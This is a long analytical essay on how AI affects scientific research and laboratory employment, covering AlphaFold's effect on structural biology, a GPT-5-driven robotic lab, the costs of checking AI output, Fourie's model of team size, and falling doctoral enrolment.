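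People who change jobs carry unwritten knowledge between laboratories, as the postdoc did with the warning about frozen samples, but an AI's private notes would stay within one laboratory. Patel expects copies of a model eventually to pool what they learn, which would spread this knowledge much faster than postdocs do. But Engram's founders expect each team to have its own model, partly because so much of what teams know is private. Competing laboratories might well prefer separate models, in which case replacing postdocs with AI would slow the spread of methods.

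An AI that kept learning would also be harder to check. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that changes after release could invalidate a model's earlier safety tests. Similarly, a laboratory that had tested its AI on made-up clotting data would need to repeat the test after each update. With a fixed model, the laboratory could at least rerun last year's analysis on the same version.

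### Which research needs it most

Continual learning matters least where the problem comes with everything needed to solve it, as in the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra answered almost perfectly. It also matters little for some work on shared data. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, spent more than a week on largely autonomous genomics research, with only high-level guidance from people. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. That model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was a hundred times larger. The task did not depend on any one laboratory's practices, such as how it stores blood.

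Long theoretical projects require more memory, but most of what must be remembered is already written down. An AI that reliably followed its own notes could probably manage such projects without changing its parameters.

The need to learn on the job is greatest in laboratories with home-built instruments, fragile samples and slow experiments, where records are sparse and each mistake wastes weeks. Even if AI did all the desk work there, someone who knew the laboratory would have to correct its plans. That person could be a technician instead of a student. A technician who stays for 20 years would know the laboratory better than students who each leave after five.

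## Whether experiments and checking limit the savings

Even an AI with a fifth-year student's knowledge of the clotting laboratory would have to wait for someone to draw the blood, and someone would have to check its conclusions. Scientists who use AI already report both problems.

### Seven hours a week

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a study by Codreanu and colleagues on how scientists use AI. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, publication records for more than 2,600 specialised AI models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists.

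*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that scientists used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields. Data analysis and modelling made up 42 per cent of the Gemini interactions, and research communication made up 14 per cent.

The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, about 14 per cent of a 50-hour week, and they spent most of the saved time on more research. The true average could be lower, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

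About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall also reports that 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A backlog can be useful if the PI can tell which ideas are best, since testing the best five of 50 should give better results than testing the best five of ten, but the laboratory still does only five experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well.

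Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

### Structural biology after AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best historical test of what happens when AI makes an expensive research task almost free. Determining one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). In July 2021, Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures at once. At $100,000 each, determining that many by experiment would have cost more than $36 billion.

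The rate of new experimental protein structures did not fall after AlphaFold's release, as it should have if predictions simply replaced experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that scientists deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid virus. More than 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

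One explanation is that a prediction can miss things that an experiment would reveal. Terwilliger and colleagues, cited by Hill and Stein, compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. Roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, while a biologist may want to know its shape when a drug is attached. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the comparison, describes the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses that still need experiments to confirm their details.

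Hill and Stein also suggest that specialists may keep doing experiments because they are good at them, even if the results have become less valuable. Grants could have a similar effect, because a laboratory with three years of funding for experiments will probably spend it on experiments.

AlphaFold also made some experiments easier. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which a biologist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and works out the structure from how the rays scatter. The last step is much easier with a similar known structure as a starting point. Before AlphaFold, biologists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close known relative than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. By then, when biologists used the shortcut for a protein without a close known relative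 and named their starting model, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation in zebrafish shows how a prediction can create bench work. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a neglected sperm protein led the team to suspect that it joined two other proteins to form the complex that the egg protein binds. The team then had to do more experiments to test this idea, and the results confirmed it.

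To see whether this happened more widely, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. The first group gained a lot of information in 2021 and the second gained little. Scientists had written at least nine times as many papers about the second group, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of the number of extra papers. In their model, a coefficient *κ* corresponds to a relative change of

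100 × (e^*κ* − 1) per cent.

One of their estimates, *κ* = 0.201, corresponds to a 22 per cent rise in papers about the newly illuminated proteins. Their three ways of counting papers gave a rise of 16 to 25 per cent on average and 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The counts exclude papers that report structures, so the rise reflects additional work on what the proteins do.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. Tests of whether potential drugs bind to the newly illuminated proteins did not increase significantly, though the estimate is noisy and companies keep many such tests secret. Biologists may first have to find out which of these proteins matter in disease.

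### Where the AlphaFold studies disagree

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experiments increased for the proteins AlphaFold predicts best. For about 530,000 proteins, they measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold could predict with high confidence, then compared the change in experimental work on well-predicted proteins with the change on poorly predicted ones. For a protein that AlphaFold could predict in full with high confidence, new structures rose by 41 per cent, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent.

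Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins that biologists chose fell by about one point. It would have risen if laboratories had moved away from poorly predicted proteins, so such a move does not seem to explain how a 41 per cent rise for some proteins could fit with Hill and Stein's flat total. Qian (2026), which Hill and Stein cite, found that biologists moved away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. That is the clearest sign in this literature of AI replacing experiments, and it points in the opposite direction from Mohnen and Gans's result.

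Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold led biologists to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found no increase in the number of proteins solved for the first time, and the newly solved proteins were closer to known ones. Structures from new protein families became rarer. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, however, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) analysed 245,396 structures and found that the share of projects devoted to novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

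That last figure assumes the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line, but it might have levelled off. However, a natural levelling-off would not explain why the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins it predicts well. Mohnen and Gans's comparison has a different weakness. AlphaFold predicts some proteins better partly because scientists already knew more about related proteins, and interest in those it predicts well might have grown at a different rate even without AI. Mohnen and Gans adjust for such differences as far as they can measure them.

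Comparisons of scientists are harder to interpret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. They acknowledge that productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the study. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, partly avoids this problem by comparing all structural biologists with other life scientists. The number of papers by structural biologists did not change, although citations to their new projects rose by 10 per cent.

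None of these studies found that biologists as a whole did fewer experiments, which is the result that matters most for bench labour. AlphaFold is much narrower than an AI with research-grade judgment, though, because it predicts protein shapes and can't work out which of a lab's planned experiments are unnecessary.

### Thirty thousand recipes in six months

Robots could relieve the bottleneck by doing the experiments. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes protein in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria and chemicals, instead of in living cells. The ingredients interact, so scientists usually have to find good recipes by trial and error.

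In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe how each round of experiments worked. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with up to 78 recipes per plate and four copies of each recipe. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, kept most plates warm for 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next plates.

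Over six rounds in six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. These prices cover only the ingredients, not the robots, the staff or the AI.

GPT-5's choices explain only part of the saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used a fixed, smaller amount of both. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the new mixture cost about $390 less per litre than the old one, and these two ingredients account for more than four-fifths of the difference. Performance also jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. But staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract at about the same time, so nobody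 can say how much each change contributed.

People still did a lot of laboratory work. They grew the bacteria, prepared the extract, wrote the robots' programs, and loaded and unloaded the robots. When GPT-5 reported in its notes that identical wells gave very different results, staff tested the chemical stocks by hand, diluted some so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The record came from manual tests in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The same recipe produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates.

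Only 2 of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental flaws, partly because the program screened its designs. In one, a unit-conversion error left every well with only two sugars. In the early rounds, another language model acted as a principal investigator and scored GPT-5's proposals, but its scores had no obvious connection to which recipes worked.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, and it made enough of 6 of them to see with a standard laboratory test.

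A student who filled 100 wells a day by hand would need about five years to test that many recipes in four copies each, and no PI would give a student that job. The robots therefore made a much larger search possible but replaced little work that students would have done. The search also suited robots unusually well because every experiment used the same steps and produced one number.

### Which bench work robots can do, and at what price

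The Ginkgo robots could dispense liquids, move plates, spin samples, keep them warm and read the results. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

In the clotting project, a robot could mix blood plasma with different amounts of the protein and time the clots. That would free the student from tedious work, but someone would still have to draw donors' blood and prepare it before it spoiled, and finding the donors would take just as long.

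Zou says that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. As an invented example, suppose that one costs $2 million, lasts eight years and needs maintenance worth 10 per cent of its price each year. It would cost $450,000 a year before materials, nearly as much as eight OHSU students. All the bench labour in the imaginary biology laboratory costs $279,000 a year. If robots could do a third of that work, about five biology laboratories of that size would have to share the equipment to break even.

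In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo, whose business is this kind of sharing, says that 95 per cent of research money now goes on people, space and equipment. He expects that with automation 90 per cent will go on chemicals and each dollar will buy ten times as much data. This is a sales pitch, and his starting figure doesn't fit every laboratory. In the imaginary laboratory, materials, services and travel already take 23 per cent of the total, including overhead. Raising that share to 90 per cent would make each dollar buy about four times as much, which would still be a very large gain.

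### What binding shows

Protein design is also divided between quick computer work and slower experiments. In Anthropic's test, Claude had 24 or 48 hours to design proteins that would stick to their targets, but testing such proteins in a laboratory still takes weeks. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked. At least one design worked for each of 14 of the 15 targets.

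When Claude worked on one target at a time, it could use up to 2,500 hours of high-end graphics processor time on each. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is $6,250 per target, or about what an OHSU student costs for five or six weeks. Claude would usually still be cheaper than a specialist, but the saving would be much smaller than on a physics calculation.

A binding test shows only that two molecules stick together under the conditions of the test, not that the designed protein changes what its target does, reaches the right part of the body or is safe. Anthropic calls a tight binder just the first step towards a drug. The binding test can also fail. Anthropic dropped a sixteenth target because it clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the results impossible to interpret.

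A binder could still be useful in basic science. If one blocked the clotting protein, the student could add the binder to blood and see whether clots formed faster. But it might stick to a part of the protein that has nothing to do with clotting, and the student would have to do the experiment to find out.

### From proofs to blood samples

As Codreanu told Hall, the time needed to check an answer affects which kinds of work AI can do. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but to confirm what a protein does, a biologist has to make it and test it in a living system.

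| Result | How someone checks it | Typical time | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program follows every step | Minutes | The formal statement may not match the original question |
| A difficult integral | A separate numerical method | Minutes to hours | Nobody may need the answer |
| The purity of a chemical | A chemist processes the raw data again | Up to an hour | The sample may be untypical |
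| A protein binder | A laboratory makes and tests it | Weeks | It may have no useful effect |
| An effect on clotting | Another group repeats it with new donors | Months | It may not matter in patients |

The times are rough estimates, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to explain much of AI's uneven progress. Schwartz could have Claude do a physics check in five minutes, but it could take until spring to discover that an AI's explanation for Monday's blood is wrong.

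Some experimental work has quick checks too. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's tests of a chemical, with no software for reading them. Claude worked out one undocumented file format and confirmed its reading by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. It then put the purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. In another part of the test, it first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. It finished each file in less than 25 minutes, while a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for the whole analysis. This was one routine sample, so it doesn't show how often Claude would catch such a mistake.

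### How checking uses up ten hours

Suppose an analysis takes a student 10 hours by hand. With AI, the student spends half an hour explaining the task, and the AI gets it wrong one time in five. If checking always reveals a mistake and the student then does the analysis by hand, mistakes add an average of two hours. The time saved is

10 − 0.5 − 2 − *c* = 7.5 − *c*,

where *c* is the number of hours spent checking.

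| How the student checks | Hours of checking | Total hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A program tests the answer | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Reads the code and tries it on made-up data | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Does the whole analysis independently | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the student already has a correct answer, so the AI has saved no time, although two independent analyses are more trustworthy than one.

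The cost of checking depends as much on who does it as on how long it takes. A student's hour costs about $31 and a PI's costs $167. If the PI had to do the three-hour check because the student could not, the check would cost about $500, while using the AI would save $235 of the student's time. The AI would be worth using only if the PI could finish in less than an hour and 25 minutes. A student's own analysis also needs some checking, so only the extra checking time that the AI's work requires should count against the savings. If the AI makes no more mistakes than the student, and its mistakes are no harder to find, there might be no extra time.

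Better AI should therefore reduce the time people spend checking its work, but only once they have good reason to trust it. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. If ten agents each produced an analysis that needed a three-hour check, the review would take 30 hours.

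A laboratory would need to run the experiment that confirms an idea whether a person or an AI had the idea. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a similar system, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, did in hours the reading and interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. If such work took two months of an 18-month project and experiments took the rest, doing it instantly would shorten the project by 11 per cent.

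### The load on reviewers

Journals ask other scientists to check papers before publication, usually without pay. Codreanu and colleagues note a widespread worry that AI-generated papers will overwhelm this system. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) links the use of language models to higher output. Scientists who publish more create more work for reviewers.

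Suppose a scientist saves seven hours a week for 46 weeks, or 322 hours a year, and uses them all to write extra papers. If each paper takes 100 hours to write and three reviewers spend six hours each on it, the scientist writes about three more papers a year and other people spend 58 hours reviewing them. If AI cuts the work on a paper to 30 hours, the scientist writes nearly 11 more, and reviewing them takes 193 hours, or 60 per cent of the time saved. Each time a rejected paper goes to another journal, it adds 18 hours of reviewing.

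Reviewers could use AI too, and it might be good at finding inconsistent numbers or missing references. But in Schwartz's project, models from three companies sometimes overlooked the same missing terms. An AI reviewer may therefore be most likely to miss the errors that an AI author makes.

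## Whether laboratories would employ fewer people

The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues mostly used the time AI saved them to do more research. A PI deciding whether to replace a postdoc who has just left may choose differently, because leaving the post empty also frees up money.

### When cheaper research creates jobs

Johan Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models this decision. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, assumes that a laboratory combines the PI's judgment, which is fixed, with execution, which the PI can buy more of. If *C* is the PI's judgment and *X* is the amount of execution, the laboratory's output is

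*C*^(1 − *β*) × *X*^*β*.

The number *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution in output. At *β* = 0.6, doubling execution raises output by only 52 per cent, because the PI has to spread the same attention over twice as much work.

Better AI has opposite effects on jobs in this model. It makes each unit of execution cheaper, so the PI buys more units. It also takes over some of the tasks in each unit, so each unit needs fewer people. Let *s* be the share of tasks that AI does, and *r* the cost of having AI do a task, as a fraction of what a person costs. Compared with a laboratory that has no AI, the number of people besides the PI is then

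(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)^(1/(1 − *β*)).

Fourie proves that, at fixed prices, this number can rise and then fall at most once as AI improves. If *r* is smaller than *β*, the turning point comes at

*s** = (*β* − *r*) / (*β*(1 − *r*)).

With *β* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the laboratory employs more people as AI takes on more tasks, until AI does about 93 per cent of them. With the same *β*, if AI cost at least 60 per cent as much as a person, the number of people would fall from the start.

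Cheaper AI therefore protects jobs for longer. On Chandra and colleagues' physics calculations, AI cost about 1 per cent as much as a student. At that price the turning point moves to 99 per cent, because the PI can afford so much more research that even the few tasks left for people add up to a lot of work.

### Who would pay for the extra research

The laboratory in Fourie's model buys more execution whenever the extra output is worth more than it costs. A company that sells its results might behave this way, but a PI in basic science sells nothing and can spend only what funders provide.

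The table shows how much this matters. The figures follow from Fourie's formula with *β* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, but they are not in his paper. Each column is scaled so that a laboratory without AI equals 1.

| Tasks that AI does | People, if funding grows as in the model | Spending on execution this requires | People, on a fixed budget | Spending that would keep everyone employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
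| 25% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 12 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 28 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 32 | 0 | – |

For most of this range, whether AI creates or removes jobs in a laboratory depends on how much money the funder provides. If AI did half the tasks, a PI with 2.5 times the money would employ more than twice as many people, while a PI with the same money as before would employ 9 per cent fewer. A 10 per cent budget increase would be enough to avoid those job losses, but at 90 per cent automation the budget would have to nearly double.

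The sizes in the second column are much less reliable than the direction of the change. Fourie considers values of *β* from 0.4 to 0.8. Across that range, the formula gives employment of 1.6 to about 400 times its starting level at 90 per cent automation. The upper figure is unrealistic, because no funder would pay for a laboratory that large and no PI could run one.

The model also leaves out the cost of materials. Twice as many clotting experiments need twice as much blood, and AI doesn't make blood cheaper. If materials originally cost half as much as labour and the budget were fixed, a laboratory in which AI did half the tasks would employ 29 per cent fewer people, instead of 9 per cent fewer. Materials for the extra experiments would use up money that could have paid staff.

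Bench work limits how far employment can fall in a laboratory, but not in a theory group, which has none. Students in the imaginary biology laboratory spend 60 per cent of their time at the bench. If people still had to do that share of the tasks, about four in five would still have jobs on a fixed budget with those material costs.

The growth of NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 gives some idea of how PIs respond to money. Congress roughly doubled the budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Universities put up new buildings, and laboratories took on more students and postdocs. When the growth stopped, more scientists were competing for the money, and the share of applications that NIH funded fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 within a few years.

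This supports the view that laboratories hire when they can afford to. But a PI with a larger grant in 1998 had little to spend it on except people, materials and equipment, and AI is now another option.

### No sign of the effect by 2025

Fourie's model predicts that at first, while AI does few tasks, teams will grow faster in research that involves less physical work. To test this, he followed 2,279 PIs through 36,186 preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. He used abstracts written before 2020 to score how physical each PI's research was, then checked whether the number of authors per preprint changed differently for PIs with different scores as AI improved.

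He found no detectable difference through December 2025. The estimate was 0.19 (standard error 0.26), slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected. He also found no effect on the number of papers per PI or the total number of authorships. These measures matter because a laboratory can grow by running more projects with the same number of people on each.

The estimate is very imprecise, however, with a 95 per cent range from −0.32 to 0.70. Within that range, if AI went from doing none of the codifiable tasks to doing all of them, teams doing purely physical research could end up anywhere from 27 per cent smaller to twice as large, relative to teams doing purely computational research.

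Fourie thinks it was too early to see any effect. He cites a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026, in which only 20 per cent regularly used coding agents and most of the growth in use had come since late December 2025. Teams form months before their papers appear, so he did not expect to see an effect before the second half of 2026.

### A forecast for 2027 or 2028

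Fourie also forecasts when teams will stop growing in research that AI could do entirely. He starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. He assumes that AI can do a share *a*/(*a* + *h*) of research tasks, where *a* is that length and *h* is the length of a typical research task, both in hours of a person's work. If a typical task takes 8 hours, AI would have to complete tasks of about 100 hours half the time to reach the 93 per cent turning point.

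He ran 20,000 simulations with different values of *β*, *r* and *h*. If every laboratory adopted AI as soon as it was capable enough, the median peak would come in early 2027. Allowing between six months and two years for adoption and publication moves the median to mid-2028, with the peak falling between mid-2027 and mid-2029 in 90 per cent of the simulations.

The forecast applies to two fields: algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science. None of the papers Fourie sampled from these fields involved physical work. He plans to test the forecast in the first half of 2030 and has already said how large a fall would count as a peak.

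The narrow range of dates depends on everyone eventually using AI for everything it can do. When Fourie instead assumed long-run adoption of between 80 and 100 per cent, teams peaked and then shrank in only half the simulations. The range also leaves out uncertainty about whether progress on software tasks reliably predicts progress on research. It may be a poor predictor for mathematics, because AI has advanced so quickly on proofs.

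The forecast also assumes that funding grows with productivity. On a fixed budget, the same formula gives a decline that starts slowly and speeds up, with no peak beforehand. A mathematics department with flat funding could therefore start shrinking before 2027.

### Larger teams on AI projects

Some evidence points towards more hiring. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied research proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones. The proposals that used AI had larger teams, covered a wider range of tasks and shifted more of their budgets towards people. Scientific results were only modestly better in the short run, with the gains concentrated among the most successful projects.

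This fits the early part of Fourie's curve, but it doesn't show that AI causes laboratories to hire. PIs with ambitious plans may be more likely both to use AI and to ask for a large team. A project that develops its own AI method also needs someone to build it, whereas a PI who pays for a general-purpose agent may not need that extra person. Comparing similar PIs before and after they adopted AI would help, though PIs may adopt it because they are about to expand.

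The same weakness affects Hao and colleagues' opposite finding, that papers using AI had fewer junior authors.

### More papers with a single author

Since 2025, more scientists have been publishing alone. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted authors on every paper posted to arXiv since 2015. The share with one author fell every year from 20.6 per cent in 2015 to 10.9 per cent in 2024. It then rose to 11.2 per cent in 2025 and reached 17.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1 per cent a year earlier. Through the first quarter of 2026, the share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject areas, so the growth of any one field can't explain the rise.

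In the first quarter of 2026, scientists posted about 3,100 more single-authored papers than a year earlier, an increase of 44 per cent. They also posted about 9,600 more papers with several authors, an increase of 17 per cent, so the single-authored papers did not replace team papers. This looks more like people doing extra work alone than like laboratories breaking up.

Alsudais does not test whether AI is the cause. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, offers more evidence that it is. In a database of more than 300 million works, the long decline in solo authorship slowed or reversed after late 2022 in 23 of 26 fields. The change was large in mathematics, computer science and psychology, where co-authors often contribute code, statistics or writing. The trend hardly changed in chemistry and physics, which depend more on laboratories and large instruments.

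The same pattern appeared among established scientists who had previously published only with others. Scientists who wrote alone stayed close to their earlier subjects, but their range of topics was 23 per cent narrower than that of scientists who wrote with co-authors. One would expect this if AI were doing some of a co-author's work. The timing fits less well, because most papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT came out. Matsui acknowledges that publication delays make it hard to date the change precisely.

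AI may mostly be replacing help with writing. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared papers in PLoS and *Nature* journals that showed strong signs of AI-assisted writing with similar papers that did not. The papers with strong signs averaged 6.13 authors and the others 6.39, a difference of 4 per cent. In the *Nature* journals alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

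*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that in the journal *PLOS ONE*, teams whose first author was not a native English speaker shrank from an average of 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, and worked less often with native speakers. Teams led by native speakers stayed at 6.61. A colleague who used to correct the English may no longer be needed as a co-author but is probably still employed.

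Zhang and colleagues found that papers with signs of AI writing had authors with, on average, 0.85 fewer years of publishing experience. If AI were mainly replacing students, one would expect the remaining authors to be more senior. Junior scientists may use AI more, so the finding doesn't prove that their jobs are safe, but it does show that smaller teams can't be taken as evidence of missing students.

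### Coders and analysts

PIs describe a more direct effect on junior staff. For the February 2026 feature that ranked science jobs by risk, *Nature* spoke to more than four dozen researchers who use AI, and many said it was already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said some basic roles in computer modelling were already becoming obsolete because AI was much better at them than entry-level scientists.

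These PIs know their own hiring plans, so their accounts deserve some weight. But everyone interviewed used AI, and the interviews don't measure how many jobs have been lost. A PI who needs less coding may also still need as many people, if students spend the time saved on experiments. A research programmer who only wrote code would be easier to replace.

Companies have already hired fewer young people for work that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other work, after accounting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Experienced workers' employment stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it.

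Laboratories could follow by employing fewer people, since their junior staff also do much of the routine work. But they have reasons to shrink more slowly. Doctoral students teach undergraduates, and many have fellowships that a PI can't spend on anything else. As Fourie points out, such funding can keep laboratories larger than their research alone would justify.

### Why fewer people started doctorates

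The number of students starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health at American universities fell by 9.9 per cent in 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). The total number of doctoral students still rose by 0.9 per cent, because students from earlier years were still enrolled.

About three-quarters of the total decline was in new students on temporary visas. *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026), a Chinese news report on the NCSES figures, reports that their number fell from 23,756 to 19,915, or 16.2 per cent, while the number of new students who were American citizens or permanent residents fell by 4.4 per cent.

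AI is an unlikely cause of the 2025 decline. Universities chose most of those students in early 2025, well before the surge in coding agents that Fourie describes. The decline in physics, where AI is especially strong, was also no larger than average. The American Institute of Physics's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) put it at 7 to 9 per cent. More than half of the physics programmes that had planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.

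Individual universities show the same pattern. The University of Pennsylvania took 527 new doctoral students in 2025, down from 656 the year before, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributes the cut to uncertainty about research funding. 周 reports that by April 2026 NIH had terminated 1,392 grants with about $539 million unspent, although it later restored some of them. Universities have good reason not to promise students five years of support when the grants that would fund it might end early.

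The figures for autumn 2026 are harder to interpret, because universities made those admissions decisions after coding agents had spread. The Association of American Universities found that doctoral admissions fell by 15 per cent across 55 of its members. Applications from abroad fell by 21 per cent, while those from American students rose by 3 per cent.

The rise in American applications is evidence against the idea that higher pay in industry is drawing Americans away from doctorates. In 2026 more Americans applied and universities admitted fewer of them, so the shortage, at least for Americans, was of places. Scarce entry-level jobs in industry may even have pushed some graduates to apply. Industry pay could still affect what people do after a doctorate, and the students whose dissertations Gross and colleagues flagged for AI writing went into industry more often.

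Either a lack of money or a reduced need for students could explain a shortage of places. The best evidence for a lack of money is the University of Arizona's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*, which describes how the university used its own funds to protect its doctoral programmes. Its offers of admission rose by 1 per cent while the national figure fell by 15 per cent. Arizona's PIs have access to the same AI as PIs elsewhere, so if AI had been the main reason for the national fall, Arizona's offers should have fallen too.

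One university is a small sample, and central funding could hide a PI's declining interest in students, because a student who costs the PI nothing is welcome even if AI could do most of the work. Still, programme directors also point to a lack of support. The Transmitter surveyed 50 of them for *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) and found that securing laboratories for new students was a major concern. Neuroscience includes a lot of bench work, which AI can't yet take over.

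AI could also reduce student numbers by putting people off academic careers. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports a survey by MIT doctoral students in which about 70 per cent of early-career mathematicians were reconsidering an academic future because of AI. About 76 per cent expected academic posts to become harder to get. Worried people are more likely to answer such a survey, and those who reconsider a career may not leave it. But if many did leave, mathematics departments could shrink even if their PIs wanted to keep hiring.

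### When a budget cut and AI arrive together

The effects of funding cuts and AI are hard to separate, partly because cuts can increase AI's effect. A PI who loses a student's funding has more reason to try AI, and may find that the laboratory manages without the student.

If a laboratory's budget fell by 20 per cent while AI took over half its tasks, it would employ 27 per cent fewer people but do 45 per cent more work, assuming the same values of *β* and *r* and leaving out materials. Without AI, the same cut would have reduced both people and work by 20 per cent. A funder looking at the results might decide that the cut had done no harm.

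Hiring after funding recovers will therefore be better evidence of AI's effect than hiring during the cuts. If money is the only reason for the current decline, laboratories should hire again once they have it, as they did when NIH's budget doubled. If AI has permanently reduced the need for people, theory groups and computational laboratories should hire fewer people per extra dollar than they used to, while bench laboratories should return to roughly their old size. The difference should appear first in postdoc hiring, because a PI can fill or drop a postdoc position within months, while a department admits doctoral students once a year and commits to them for five years.
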